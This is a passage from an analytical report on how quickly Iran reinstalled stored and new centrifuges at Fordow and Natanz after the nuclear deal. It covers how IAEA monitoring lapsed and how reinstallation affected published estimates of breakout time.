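Fourteen months after the restart, Iran carried out the step Salehi had talked about. A law passed in December 2020 required it. The IAEA's *Iran Announces Plans to Enrich Uranium to 20 Percent at Fordow* (2021) quotes the letter in which Iran told the inspectors on 31 December that it intended to produce uranium enriched up to 20 percent at Fordow. The IAEA's *Verificación y vigilancia en la República Islámica del Irán* (2021), the Spanish text of its next report, gives a day-by-day account of what happened.

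On 2 January inspectors found a sealed cylinder at Fordow that Iran had brought from Natanz. It contained 137.2 kilograms of uranium already enriched to 4.1 percent. On 3 January the plant's operator asked them to remove the seal. The IAEA replied that Iran first had to submit an updated description of the plant's design, as its ordinary safeguards agreement required. Iran submitted it on 4 January. Inspectors checked the plant against it, confirmed that Iran had rearranged the six cascades into three linked pairs, and removed the seal. Iran connected the cylinder and started production that day.

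The interval between announcement and production was again four days, part of which went on paperwork. The only substantial pipework was in the rearrangement, which restored the links between cascades that Iran had removed from Fordow in 2015 and 2016. The agency's account gives no date for this work, which was complete by the time inspectors examined the new layout. It may have taken those four days or all of December, when the AEOI already knew what the law required. Removing the pipes evidently did not delay Iran for long once it wanted the links back.

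Kamalvandi said on television that the job had taken 12 hours and that enrichment was under way in two cascades, according to IRNA's *20% Uranium Enrichment Started in Fordow Facility* (2021). The IAEA referred to six cascades in a statement carried by AFP's *Iran has started enriching uranium to 20 percent* (2021). The 12 hours may have covered the time from the order to stable production, but they can't have covered everything that had to happen since the letter.

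This seems to support Salehi's five-day claim, though the task would have been harder in 2017. By January 2021, all six cascades had been enriching for at least eleven months and their crews were in practice. In 2017, Iran would have had to start the cascades and link them in the same week. Raw material would not have caused a delay, since the deal allowed Iran a stock equivalent to 202.8 kilograms of uranium at up to 3.67 percent, more than the cylinder contained.

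The three linked pairs then ran steadily. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2021), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, calculated that by the autumn of 2021 Fordow was producing about 13 kilograms of 20 percent uranium a month.

### IR-6 machines in the same wing

Fordow's wing had once held eight cascades, and Iran had completely removed two of them. On 28 January 2021, Iran gave the IAEA a new plan for eight cascades of IR-1s, IR-6s or both (IAEA, 2021). Within days it said it had begun installing IR-6s (Murphy, 2021, *Iran Deepens Breach of Nuclear Deal at Underground Enrichment Site*). The six remaining IR-1 cascades were still running, so the new machines presumably went into the two empty places.

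Installing the two IR-6 cascades took far longer than anything else at the site. By 9 November 2021, nine months after the reported start, one cascade of 166 IR-6s was in place and the second had only 23 machines, according to Albright and colleagues. Those nine months in a stripped space can't be fairly compared with the four days for a complete cascade, because too much else was different. Iran had to manufacture the IR-6s, rather than take old machines from storage. Sabotage hit the Natanz plant in April and a centrifuge factory near Karaj in June, and Iran may well have sent parts and people to Natanz first. Iran also changed the design partway through. In July it told the IAEA that it would modify the pipework so that it could switch the cascades more easily between enriching uranium to 5 percent and to 20 percent, and by 12 October it had modified the second cascade. This delayed the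 work somewhat in 2021 but would save time at any later change of enrichment level.

In November 2022 Iran began using both IR-6 cascades to enrich to 60 percent, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *Iran Enriching to up to 60% At Fordow, Plans Massive Expansion*. VOA reported that inspectors made an unannounced visit on 21 January 2023 and found the two cascades linked in a way "substantially different" from what Iran had declared. Iran had stopped the deal's extra monitoring by then, so the inspectors had less information than in 2019. Even though this was still one of the most closely watched rooms in the country, they learned of the change to its pipework because they happened to visit on the right day.

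## Natanz: machines brought back from storage and newer ones added, 2019–2025

In the autumn of 2019 Iran took two complete cascades out of storage, rebuilt them in the pilot plant at Natanz, and had both enriching uranium within 52 days of telling the inspectors. These 328 centrifuges had spent more than three and a half years in Hall B, detached from their pipework, whereas the machines at Fordow had stayed in place. Their return is therefore the closest thing in Iran's record to a direct test of how long reinstallation takes.

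### Two cascades return from Hall B

On 8 September 2019, three days after dropping the deal's limits on advanced centrifuges, Iran wrote to the IAEA that it would reinstall the piping in two of the pilot plant's six lines. One line was for a cascade of 164 IR-4 centrifuges and the other for a cascade of 164 IR-2ms. Iran had removed both cascades under the deal, according to The Jordan Times' *Iran commits new breach of nuclear deal, expands enrichment* (2019). It took the machines from storage, according to *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report Analysis* (2019), a memo from FDD, a Washington think tank that opposed the deal.

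On the day of the letter, inspectors saw Iran preparing to lay the pipes. On 25 September, 17 days later, the IAEA found the piping unfinished, but Iran had begun installing centrifuges in both lines. By 21 October (day 43) both cascades were back in place, according to the IAEA's next quarterly report, and by 30 October (day 52) both were accumulating enriched uranium. These are inspection dates, so Iran may have reached each stage some days earlier.

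Seals and cameras covered Hall B, so Iran could hardly have removed and overhauled these machines before 8 September without the inspectors noticing. The starting date is therefore more certain than at Fordow, where technicians could prepare machines already in the plant. Iran may still have planned the work and made spare parts beforehand.

The crews brought in the centrifuges before the piping was finished. If they began shortly before 25 September, they placed 328 machines in about four weeks, or roughly a dozen a day.

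Iran was even faster to undo another of the deal's restrictions, which made the pilot plant remix its enriched and depleted uranium. For almost four years, this had stopped Iran from keeping any of the plant's product. On 8 September inspectors found that Iran had already altered the headers (the main pipes that serve a line) in two other lines to collect the two streams separately. By 25 September the small cascades in those lines were accumulating enriched uranium or ready to do so.

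Based on FDD's figures, the two large cascades added about 1,150 SWU a year, a quarter of the capacity of the 5,060 permitted IR-1s, with far fewer machines. FDD put an IR-2m operating in a cascade at 3.7 SWU a year and an IR-1 at 0.9, and guessed that an IR-4 produces about a tenth less than an IR-2m.

The reinstalled centrifuges also kept working. On 31 August 2020 inspectors found all 164 IR-2ms and 156 of the IR-4s enriching, according to an IAEA report that the UN Security Council circulated. Whoever took these cascades apart in 2015 and 2016 evidently didn't do the "quick and dirty job" that Gary Samore had considered possible. The IR-4s are better evidence of this than the IR-2ms, because Iran had about a thousand more IR-2ms in Hall B and could have replaced any that failed. It had no such reserve of IR-4s, since every one it had stored under the deal was already installed.

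A third cascade in the same building took far longer than the six weeks Iran had needed with the stored types. On 25 September 2019 Iran told the IAEA that it would also build a cascade of 164 IR-6s, a newer type of which it had no cascade in storage. It had 30 enriching by 5 November, 120 by August 2020 and 133 by February 2021, but inspectors did not report a full 164 until 25 May 2021, twenty months after the announcement.

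The building, the inspectors and the political climate were the same for all three cascades, so most of the difference probably comes from already having the machines. Some of it must have other causes, because Iran had less reason to hurry when a partly filled cascade could already enrich uranium, and it lost a factory to fire during the same twenty months.

### The move underground

For the first year after these breaches, Iran kept running the 30 IR-1 cascades that the deal allowed at the main plant and added nothing there. On 20 July 2020, it told the IAEA that it would move three cascades from the pilot plant into the main plant's underground halls, one each of IR-2m, IR-4 and IR-6 centrifuges.

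The fire earlier that month seems to have prompted the move. It destroyed the above-ground building at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges, and Iran Times (2020) called the fire an apparent act of sabotage. (The newspaper dates Iran's announcement to January 2020, but the letter that the IAEA cites is from July.) The pilot plant was also above ground, so its cascades were more exposed than those in the main plant.

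Iran changed this plan twice. After the letter, it said it would leave the pilot plant's cascades in place and build equivalent ones underground. It later told the IAEA that it would move the existing cascades after all.

Iran moved the IR-2m cascade first, and inspectors' visits date the move fairly closely. The cascade was still enriching in the pilot plant on 31 August, and by 2 September Iran had laid the headers and branch pipes for all three cascades underground. On 27 September inspectors found that Iran had dismantled the cascade, and on 11 October they found it installed in the main plant. Iran had connected it to the feed and withdrawal stations by 9 November and began feeding in uranium on 14 November, according to the IAEA's *Iran Feeds Advanced Centrifuges with Uranium* (2020).

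So the cascade was out of use for at most 75 days. Iran took no more than 41 days to dismantle it, carry the machines across the site and mount them again, adding ten to reach the 174 that a cascade in the main plant holds. For the remaining 34 days the cascade was complete but not enriching. Iran spent part of that time connecting the machines and may have spent some of it waiting for an order. A count of mounted centrifuges therefore rises before actual capacity does, in this case by about a month.

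The IR-4 cascade took much longer. Iran had begun to install it by 9 November 2020, had finished by 21 February 2021 and was feeding it by 15 March, 238 days after the letter. Although Iran called this a transfer, most of the machines can't have come from the pilot plant. The IR-4 line there still had 119 machines enriching in February, down from 156 the previous August, so it could have supplied fewer than 40 of the 174 needed underground. Iran had stored only one cascade of IR-4s under the deal, the one in the pilot plant, so the rest of the underground machines were presumably new.

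### Six cascades of IR-2ms

In December 2020 Iran's parliament passed the law that also led to 20 percent enrichment at Fordow, and Albright and colleagues link Iran's nuclear steps over the following months to it. Iran announced three more IR-2m cascades for the main plant on 2 December, as the IAEA (2020) reported, and another two on 15 February 2021, which made six with the one from the pilot plant.

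The first of the new cascades was enriching by 30 January (UN Security Council, 2021), 59 days after Iran announced it. The next was enriching by 7 March, and *Iran installed advanced enriching machines in Natanz, IAEA says* (Shafaq News, 2021) reports that another was enriching by 31 March. By 21 April all six were in place, along with a second cascade of IR-4s (Murphy, 2021).

In April Iran also announced six more IR-1 cascades, with 1,024 machines in total (IAEA, 2021), and then four more cascades of IR-4s. The plans Iran had announced by then would have given the main plant 49 cascades, according to IAEA (2021) figures. The table shows their status up to late May 2021. Most of the dates are when inspectors confirmed a step or the IAEA reported it.

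| Cascade | Announced | Installed by | Enriching by | Days from announcement to enriching | Where the machines came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR-2m and IR-4, pilot plant | 8 Sept 2019 | 21 Oct 2019 | 30 Oct 2019 | 52 | Storage in Hall B |
| IR-6, pilot plant | 25 Sept 2019 | 25 May 2021 (all 164) | 5 Nov 2019 (first 30) | 41 for the first 30 | Probably new production |
| 1st IR-2m, main plant | 20 July 2020 | 11 Oct 2020 | 14 Nov 2020 | 117 | Pilot plant, and Hall B before that |
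| 1st IR-4, main plant | 20 July 2020 | 21 Feb 2021 | 15 March 2021 | 238 | Probably new production for the most part |
| 2nd IR-2m, main plant | 2 Dec 2020 | 30 Jan 2021 | 30 Jan 2021 | 59 | Not reported; Hall B held enough |
| 3rd IR-2m, main plant | 2 Dec 2020 | 21 Feb 2021 | 7 March 2021 | 95 | Not reported; Hall B held enough |
| 4th IR-2m, main plant | 2 Dec 2020 | 7 March 2021 | 31 March 2021 | 119 | Not reported; Hall B held enough |
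| 5th and 6th IR-2m, main plant | 15 Feb 2021 | 21 April 2021 | Unclear | Unclear | Not reported; Hall B held enough |
| 2nd IR-4, main plant | 15 March 2021 | 21 April 2021 | 24 May 2021 | 70 | Probably new production |
| IR-6, main plant | 20 July 2020 | Not begun by 24 May 2021 | – | – | – |
| Six of IR-1s, main plant | 12 April 2021 | Not begun by 24 May 2021 | – | – | – |
| Four more of IR-4s, main plant | 20 April 2021 | Not begun by 24 May 2021 | – | – | – |

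The IAEA's reports don't give the origin of the later IR-2ms, but the numbers suggest they came from Hall B. Iran had stored about 1,170 IR-2ms there under the deal, enough for all six cascades, which needed 1,044. Some of the machines may be new, though, because Iran was still producing centrifuge parts throughout.

The IAEA's reports on the main plant's IR-6 cascade conflict. In February 2021 the agency reported that Iran was still installing the cascade, but in May it reported that the work had not begun. Iran may have started and then moved the machines elsewhere, or the February report may have counted preparatory work.

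Iran left nearly all of its roughly 12,000 stored IR-1s where they were. It used some as spares, taking 221 from Hall B in the three reporting periods up to February 2021, but the number running in the main plant stayed at 5,060. The six additional cascades announced in April would have used only about a twelfth of the stock. Leaving the IR-1s in storage made sense for Iran because the IR-2m is much stronger, but it meant that Iran had not yet tried to reinstall most of the machines it had dismantled.

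### How many cascades a month

Iran's fastest documented installation rate in these years was about two cascades a month. The main plant had four complete cascades of advanced machines on 21 February 2021 and eight by 21 April. Adding four cascades in 59 days works out to about twelve centrifuges a day, close to the rough figure for the pilot plant in 2019.

Over longer periods the rate was lower. In early September 2020, Iran had laid pipes for the first three advanced cascades but installed no machines. By 21 April 2021 it had completed eight, or about one a month. It completed none between then and 24 May. In 2019, Iran installed two cascades at the pilot plant in 43 days, or about one and a half a month, but it built them side by side and then stopped, so this is weak evidence of a rate it could have kept up.

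The sixth cascade of IR-2m centrifuges gives the most useful figure for how long a single cascade took to install. The IAEA reported on 7 March 2021 that Iran had not yet started to install it, and it was in place on 21 April. Installing this advanced cascade therefore took at most 45 days, in an underground hall that already had power, feed lines and trained staff. Iran also worked on the fifth IR-2m cascade and the second IR-4 cascade during those weeks.

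Iran had removed most of its IR-2ms in 2015 and early 2016 at a similar pace, but it had little reason to hurry either time.

Iran kept adding advanced cascades after 2021, and by the time Israel and the United States bombed the site in June 2025, the main plant held many more than the eight it had in spring 2021. The pace of this later growth is less certain. One estimate for 2025, about six cascades a month, would be three times the spring 2021 rate, but it is best treated as unconfirmed. It would be as reliable as the 2021 rate only if it came from two dated inspections that counted installed cascades. The estimate could be too high if it included cascades that were only planned, or ones that Iran had installed earlier and only then begun to feed.

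### The explosion of April 2021

An explosion damaged the main plant on 11 April 2021, and Iran blamed Israel. *Iran Fails to Explain Uranium Traces Found at Several Sites* (Murphy, 2021) cites an unnamed senior diplomat who said that Iran had been using between 35 and 37 cascades there before the blast. This fits the inspectors' figures for the end of March, which total 30 cascades of IR-1s, four of IR-2ms and one of IR-4s.

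Six weeks later, on 24 May, the IAEA found 38 cascades installed but only 20 in use: 15 of the 30 IR-1 cascades, three of the six IR-2m cascades and both IR-4 cascades. The Institute for Science and International Security (2021) inferred that the attack had destroyed the other 15 IR-1 and three IR-2m cascades, and calculated that the plant's output had fallen by at least half.

This is a reasonable inference for the IR-1s, since all 30 cascades had been working before. It is weaker for the IR-2ms, because only four of the six cascades had been enriching at the end of March. Three in use was therefore a net loss of one, and the others may not have started yet. A cascade can also be idle because it lacks power or because technicians are still checking it, and the inspectors listed all 18 as installed.

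After the attack, Iran expanded its enrichment elsewhere. Two days later, it told the inspectors that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, and on 17 April it began doing so at the pilot plant with the IR-4s and IR-6s there. Iran had rebuilt the IR-4 line in 2019. This added modestly to its capacity at the time, but eighteen months later Iran used the line to reach its highest enrichment level yet. Iran was still enriching to 60 percent in both lines in November 2022, according to an IAEA update published by Iran Watch.

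Fifteen IR-1 cascades contain about 2,500 centrifuges, and Hall B had been holding more than 11,000 that Iran could draw on to repair the main plant. If the institute was right about the losses, this was the first time Iran had reason to bring back thousands of stored IR-1s. This case would have been the most informative about reinstalling IR-1s, but it is one of the most poorly documented because inspectors could no longer see the recordings from the store by then.

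### Why it didn't go faster

Politics explains the longest delays. When Iran declared itself free of the deal's operational limits in January 2020, it had a thousand IR-2ms in Hall B and a crew that had just reinstalled two cascades. It then waited six months to announce a move to the main plant, a delay that no engineering problem explains. Because Iran was still letting inspectors see everything, the Arms Control Association had concluded in November 2019 that Iran was applying pressure to win economic benefits, not racing for a bomb.

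Iran sped up under the December 2020 law. The first cascade announced after the law took 59 days to start enriching, half as long as the transferred cascade had taken. Iran wanted to look fast because it was in a standoff with the new US president, Joe Biden, over who should move first to rescue the deal. The rate of spring 2021 is therefore probably closer to Iran's real ability than any rate from 2019 or 2020. However, Iran still chose that rate for bargaining, and it worked with inspectors in the building and announced each step in advance.

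The intervals in the table are therefore best read as upper limits on the time Iran needed. Iran showed that it could return two cascades in 52 days, but that doesn't rule out its doing so in 30. Critics of the deal could fairly point to this, since a government in a hurry could run several crews day and night and skip some of the tests.

A larger job might also have gone more slowly than these cases suggest. The pilot plant is a small building with its own services, next to the storage area, and Iran returned only two cascades to it. Seventy cascades would need far more technicians, and more faulty parts would turn up. Multiplying the time for two cascades, or assuming that Iran could build all seventy at once, would miss these bottlenecks.

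The main physical limit on installing the newer types was the supply of machines. Cascades that Iran could fill with machines stored in Hall B took weeks or a few months to install, while the underground IR-4 cascade took seven months and the IR-6 cascade in the pilot plant took twenty. Sabotage of the assembly building in 2020 and the Karaj factory in 2021 made the shortage worse. Iran also had to find materials, and from September 2019 onward it made rotor tubes from carbon fibre that was not under IAEA surveillance. This suggests that the monitored supply was too small or that Iran preferred not to depend on it.

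Pipework seems to have delayed Iran less. In the autumn of 2020 it began turning part of the main plant's building into a new research area. It told the inspectors about the conversion in October, and by 7 February 2021 it had installed branch pipes there for 18 cascades. That is roughly four or five cascades' worth a month, more than twice as fast as Iran ever filled cascades with machines in this period. In mid-May the IAEA still saw only limited progress on the rest of the infrastructure for those 18. If Iran decides early enough where the machines will go, it can lay the pipes in advance so that they don't delay the machines.

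Installation took longer where the old pipes were unusable. Iran had filled the pilot plant's first line with resin in 2016, and on 1 June 2020 it announced that it would use the line again. It had not started on the branch pipes for the new cascades by the end of October, but it had finished them by 13 February 2021, more than eight months after the announcement. Iran apparently had not treated the line as urgent, so it may have done no work on it for most of that time.

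### What the inspectors lost sight of

The IAEA first learned of every cascade in the table from Iran's own letters. As far as anyone knows, there was no secret withdrawal from Hall B for the seals to expose. Until 23 February 2021, monitoring let the IAEA check Iran's statements and date each stage.

On that day Iran stopped the deal's additional monitoring. Two days earlier it had agreed with the IAEA on a temporary arrangement, under which cameras and other devices would keep recording for up to three months but inspectors would not see the data. The recordings were meant to let the agency reconstruct what had happened if the deal was revived. In May the two sides extended the arrangement by a month, to 24 June.

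Inspectors could no longer enter the enrichment plants on any day they asked, but they still had regular access and so could count cascades. The dates for spring 2021 are therefore about as reliable as the earlier ones. However, in May 2021 the IAEA listed what it could no longer verify, including whether the stored centrifuges and their equipment were still in storage or had been used to replace failed machines. It also couldn't verify how many rotor tubes, bellows and complete rotors Iran was making, or what it used them for.

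The two gaps are worse in combination. An inspector who found a new IR-2m cascade in the main plant could normally tell whether it came from Hall B, by checking the store, or from a workshop, by checking rotor output. After February 2021 neither check was available. Iran had suspended the rule requiring it to provide design information early, but it kept sending the IAEA updated plans for the plant, so the agency often knew what Iran intended to install without knowing what it had in stock.

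In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and other monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under the deal. Until then there had been some hope of recovering the recordings and closing the gap. Afterwards there were no more recordings to recover, and any later count of centrifuges would have to rely on Iran's word for the missing period. The agency could still count the cascades it saw in the halls at Natanz and Fordow, but it could not determine how many centrifuges Iran owned or rule out that some had gone to a site it had never visited.

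## How much time the storage of centrifuges added to a breakout

Storing Iran's surplus centrifuges in Hall B added roughly three to five months to the longest stage of a breakout, compared with leaving the same machines connected but switched off. Destroying them would have added about six months. Both figures are rough estimates from a simple public model. They are much shorter than the one-year breakout time the deal promised because much of that year depended on a separate cap on how much enriched uranium Iran could hold.

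### The uranium stock and the running machines

Breakout time is roughly the enrichment work that remains, divided by the capacity for doing it. The deal increased the work by capping Iran's stock of enriched uranium gas at 300 kilograms, so Iran would have to start mostly from natural uranium. It also reduced the capacity by removing two thirds of Iran's centrifuges. The two effects multiply, so each limit adds much more time when the other is in force.

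Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, published figures with the Washington Institute in March 2015 that separate the effect of having fewer centrifuges from the effect of losing the enriched uranium stock. He assumed that an IR-1 does 1 SWU a year. With about 18,000 IR-1s, Iran would have needed four to six weeks to make a bomb's worth of material from its existing stock of 3.5 percent uranium, or about three months from natural uranium. With 9,000, it would have needed three months from the stock, or six to seven months from natural uranium. Halving the number of machines or removing the stock therefore more than doubled the time, and doing both made it five or six times as long.

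The cap on Iran's uranium stock was easier to undo than the limit on centrifuges, because Iran would have to install any centrifuges it added. In *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, his testimony to the US Senate that August, Albright (2015) expected the 5,060 permitted IR-1s to produce about 100 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas a month, a third of the allowance. Iran would have to dilute or export uranium almost monthly to stay under the cap. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) had pointed out before the deal that Iran could shorten its breakout time by doing nothing, and could blame a broken conversion plant or a late shipment.

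Iran openly exceeded the cap, which explains most of the fall in its breakout time during the first year of breaches. By June 2020 it held 1,088 kilograms of uranium enriched to between 2 and 4.5 percent, which the Arms Control Association considered more than enough for one bomb if Iran enriched it further. Estimates of the breakout time had by then fallen to three to six months, although nearly all of the dismantled centrifuges were still in Hall B.

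### One calculation, step by step

*Coming Up Short* (Sharp 2026) offers a model simple enough to check by hand. Matthew Sharp, who had just written about the 2026 US–Iranian nuclear talks in *Foreign Affairs* with Nate Swanson, calls these calculations "cartoonish". He built them to compare one set of limits with another, and this report uses them the same way.

Sharp splits a breakout into two stages. Iran first enriches natural uranium to 3.67 percent, the highest level the deal allowed, and then enriches that material to 90 percent. The second stage takes about 40 kilograms of 3.67 percent uranium for each kilogram of weapons-grade product, so making the 25 kilograms needed for a bomb takes about 1,000 kilograms of 3.67 percent uranium. Iran could use less if it added an intermediate step at 20 percent, but that would take longer. Each kilogram of 3.67 percent uranium takes about 4.7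 SWU to make. Sharp gives the waste from this stage as 0.003 percent uranium-235, but his results fit 0.3 percent, so this is probably a slip.

Under the deal Iran already had 300 of the 1,000 kilograms, and making the other 700 would take about 3,300 SWU. The permitted centrifuges did about 5,000 SWU a year, or 417 a month, so Iran would have its 1,000 kilograms after about eight months if it brought back no stored machines. Sharp leaves this case out, but it is the natural baseline because it shows what would have happened if Iran had destroyed the surplus centrifuges.

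He assumes instead that Iran reinstalls two cascades of 170 IR-1s every month and that each starts working the month after. Output rises from 417 SWU in the first month to 445 in the second and 587 in the seventh, when the material is ready. Reinstalling some 2,000 centrifuges would have saved Iran little more than a month, because two cascades of IR-1s add only about 7 percent to the capacity already running, and those that arrive in the fifth or sixth month have hardly any time left to contribute.

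The same arithmetic works for other assumptions about the stored machines. Albright assumed Iran would reinstall its roughly 1,000 stronger IR-2ms first, and each would do about 4 SWU a year. At the other extreme, if Iran had left all the surplus centrifuges from the main plant and Fordow connected and could have restarted them on the first day, they would have added about 16,000 SWU a year to the 5,000 already running.

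| What happens to the surplus centrifuges | Months until Iran has 1,000 kg of 3.67 percent uranium |
|---|---|
| Iran has destroyed them, or never reinstalls them | 7.9 |
| IR-1s return from storage, two cascades a month | 6.6 |
| IR-2ms return first, then IR-1s, two cascades a month | 5.2 |
| All are still connected and restart on the first day | 1.9 |

Storing the centrifuges added between 3.3 and 4.7 months to the 1.9 months that a breakout would have taken if they had stayed connected. That is between half and four fifths of the six months that destroying them would have added. The IR-2ms account for a large part of the difference. They were only 8 percent of the machines Iran removed, but if Iran had destroyed them and stored the rest, a breakout would have taken 6.6 months instead of 5.2. Destroying the 12,000 IR-1s as well would have added only another 1.3 months.

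The bottom row probably overstates how much time storage added. Most of the removed machines had not been in use before the deal, so some would probably have failed when started if they had stayed in place. Even the idle cascades at Fordow took up to 20 days to restart in 2019. If Iran had needed a few extra weeks to restart connected machines, storage would have added that much less time to a breakout.

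These figures also depend on the cap. If Iran had already held 1,000 kilograms, it could have skipped the first stage, whatever it had done with its centrifuges. The second stage takes about 1,000 SWU, or 2.4 months of work for the permitted machines alone. If Iran had respected the cap but kept every centrifuge running, the two stages together would, by coincidence, also have taken about 2.4 months. With both limits in force and no reinstallation, they take more than ten months.

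Sharp calculates that a breakout under the 2015 deal would take nine months, with seven for the first stage and just under two for the second. Adding time to reconnect the cascades for higher enrichment brings his estimate "closer to a year", though he admits that this adjustment involves some hand-waving.

### When capacity comes back gradually

A general rule follows from this kind of accounting. Suppose that a job would take a time W at full capacity, and that the operator restores capacity evenly from nothing to full over a period T. During that period capacity averages half its full level, so by the end the operator has done only as much work as a complete plant would have done in T/2. From then on the plant runs at full speed, but it stays T/2 behind. If nothing at all can run for some initial period S, while crews lay pipes or test the power supply, the delay grows by S:

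time to finish = W + T/2 + S

A job that takes twelve months at full capacity will take fourteen if the operator restores the capacity steadily over four months. The delay is only two months because the plant does useful work while crews are still rebuilding it. If a share f of the capacity never stopped, the delay falls to (1 − f) × T/2, where T is the rebuilding time.

The rule holds only when the job takes longer than the rebuilding, as a long AI training run on a reassembled cluster might. If the operator finishes the job before all the equipment is back, the delay is less than T/2, because the job didn't need the missing equipment.

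Iran's stored centrifuges fall outside the rule for this reason. At two cascades a month, Iran would have needed more than three years to reinstall all 13,000, and half of that time is about nineteen months. But Iran would have had a first bomb's worth of 3.67 percent uranium in five to seven months, with at most about fourteen of the roughly 77 cascades back in place. The great majority of the IR-1s in Hall B could not have affected a race for one bomb, however carefully the inspectors sealed them.

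The result would be different if Iran could have reinstalled everything much faster. In 2016 Salehi, Iran's atomic energy chief, claimed that the country could restore its earlier capacity within 45 days, according to the Belfer Center's *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*. In that case the rule does apply. About a quarter of the capacity was still running, so a 45-day rebuild would have added only about 17 days to a breakout. But that would have required reinstalling about 290 machines a day. Iran's best documented rate between 2019 and 2021 was about 12 a day, and even the six cascades a month reported for 2025 would be only about 35 a day.

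### The estimates of 2015

The US government said that for ten years the deal would keep Iran at least twelve months away from having enough material for a bomb. The government was hardly neutral, since it had negotiated the deal and was trying to get it past Congress. The White House claimed in its guide to the agreement, *JCPOA What You Need to Know*, that it had met all its bottom lines. But Dan Coats, Donald Trump's director of national intelligence, gave a similar estimate in January 2019, when Trump had already left the deal and had good reason to want a lower one.

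It is less clear whether the twelve-month estimate allowed for reinstallation. FPRI, which opposed the terms under negotiation, wrote in early 2015 that Secretary of State John Kerry's figure assumed Iran would bring no more centrifuges into operation for a year. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016), the figure assumed only that the IR-2ms would stay in storage. Sharp's estimate is close to a year with IR-1s reinstalled. All three are outsiders' reconstructions, but none includes reinstalled IR-2ms.

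Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz told the Senate that Iran would need two to three years to reinstall all its dismantled equipment. Albright calculated that this meant two to three cascades a month, and added that another of the six powers assumed no more than two. These were good forecasts, since Iran's fastest documented rate in 2021 was about two a month. But the total time was a misleading answer to the senators' worry, because Iran could shorten a breakout by reinstalling only its thousand best machines. At the rate Moniz's estimate implied, that would take about three months.

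Albright calculated how much reinstalling stored centrifuges would shorten a breakout. With about 6,000 IR-1s, 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and nothing reinstalled, he estimated an average breakout time of twelve to fourteen months, which agreed with the government's estimate. If Iran reinstalled IR-1s at two cascades a month, the average fell to nine or ten months. If it reinstalled the IR-2ms first, the average fell to six or seven. He thought the drop to nine or ten months was not very significant given all the uncertainties, but he told the senators that six to seven months appeared to contradict the claim of a year.

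On 18 August 2015, Albright published a fuller study with Houston Wood and Andrea Stricker. According to the institute's later account, they estimated a breakout time of seven months if Iran redeployed the IR-2ms. The institute called redeployment in a breakout "a likely development". Sharp's model gives a similar result. If Iran reinstalls the IR-2ms first, the first stage takes 5.2 months and the second a little over one.

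Albright's institute took no position on whether Congress should support the deal, saying that neutrality would make its analysis sounder. But Albright urged the United States to make sure, by further negotiation if necessary, that Iran dismantled its IR-2m centrifuges in a way that made them difficult or impossible to redeploy. He also pointed out that the deal left much of the equipment for feeding in and withdrawing uranium in place at the main plant, which would give Iran a head start.

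In June 2015, before the text was final, Albright (2015) proposed a test for any agreement in *Evaluating Key Components of a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*. Iran should not be able to significantly reverse the reduction in its centrifuge programme within twelve months of starting. Storage fails this test on the assumptions he used in August. After a year of reinstalling two cascades a month, IR-2ms first, Iran would have had an enrichment capacity of about 12,000 SWU a year, more than double what the deal allowed it to run.

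All these estimates depend on how much work an IR-1 does, which is uncertain. According to another Washington Institute analysis from 2015, Salehi had put the output of an IR-1 at the equivalent of about 1.3 SWU a year, higher than the inspectors' data suggested. If he was right, the breakout time was seven or eight months even without the stored machines. The IAEA's data, which show IR-1s only occasionally reaching 1 SWU a year, are more trustworthy than a remark by an official promoting the programme. Still, a modest error in the IR-1's assumed output could change the estimate as much as the disagreement over reinstallation does.

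The protection was temporary in any case, because the deal would eventually have let Iran put its best stored machines back into use. Iran's confidential enrichment plan, which leaked in 2016, called for taking IR-2ms or IR-4s out of storage from year 11 of the deal. The institute estimated that the breakout time would be four months by the end of year 13. Sharp's method gives the same answer for the plan's 12,500 SWU a year.

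### Estimates for a revived or a new deal

By the time the United States and Iran were negotiating a return to the deal in 2021 and 2022, Iran had many more advanced centrifuges to put into storage. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) warned that returning to the letter of the agreement would give far less confidence than it originally had.

Misztal and Ruhe (2022), in *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0*, tried to estimate how much less breakout time a revived deal would give. They wrote for JINSA, a Washington think tank that opposed returning to the deal and wanted Iran to destroy its advanced centrifuges or ship them out. In July 2019, two months before Iran brought its first cascades back from storage, JINSA's *If Time Runs Out Again* listed reinstalling dismantled centrifuges among the most likely and feasible ways for Iran to cut its breakout time.

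Misztal and Ruhe assumed that Iran would store about 1,850 advanced centrifuges and 1,200 IR-1s, keep 5,060 IR-1s running, and reinstall the stored ones at the start of a breakout.

| Step in JINSA's estimate | Weeks |
|---|---|
| Take equipment out of storage and reinstall it | 3 |
| Produce about 590 kg of 3.67 percent uranium | 15 |
| Reconfigure the cascades | 2 |
| Produce about 140 kg of 20 percent uranium | 4.7 |
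| Produce about 28 kg of 90 percent uranium | 1.5 |

They give the total as 6.5 months, but the steps add up to 26 weeks, which is six calendar months. They seem to have counted four weeks to a month. Their second estimate, 4.8 months if Iran completed its planned expansion before a deal, is likewise about four and a half calendar months.

Three weeks is far too short for reinstallation, judging by what Iran had done by then. Iran would have to mount nearly 150 centrifuges a day, which is about as fast as it took machines out in 2015 and more than ten times as fast as it had put them back. At two cascades a month, the advanced machines would take about five and a half months to return. They make up 56 percent of the capacity in JINSA's scenario, so by the T/2 rule the delay would be about a month and a half instead of three weeks, and the total breakout time would rise to just under seven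 months. Even with a realistic installation rate, storage would not have restored a one-year breakout time, because the stored machines were now several times as strong as the IR-1 and Iran needed to bring back far fewer of them.

Other estimates from the period were similar. By then, supporters and opponents of the deal disagreed much less about the breakout time than about whether six months was worth having. JNS's *Iran accelerated its deployment of advanced centrifuges* quotes the Institute for Science and International Security's estimate that breakout would take five to six months if Iran stored its advanced machines instead of destroying them. The Quincy Institute, which argued for a revived deal, accepted that breakout under it would take six to nine months instead of twelve, but still thought the United States would be better off with the deal.

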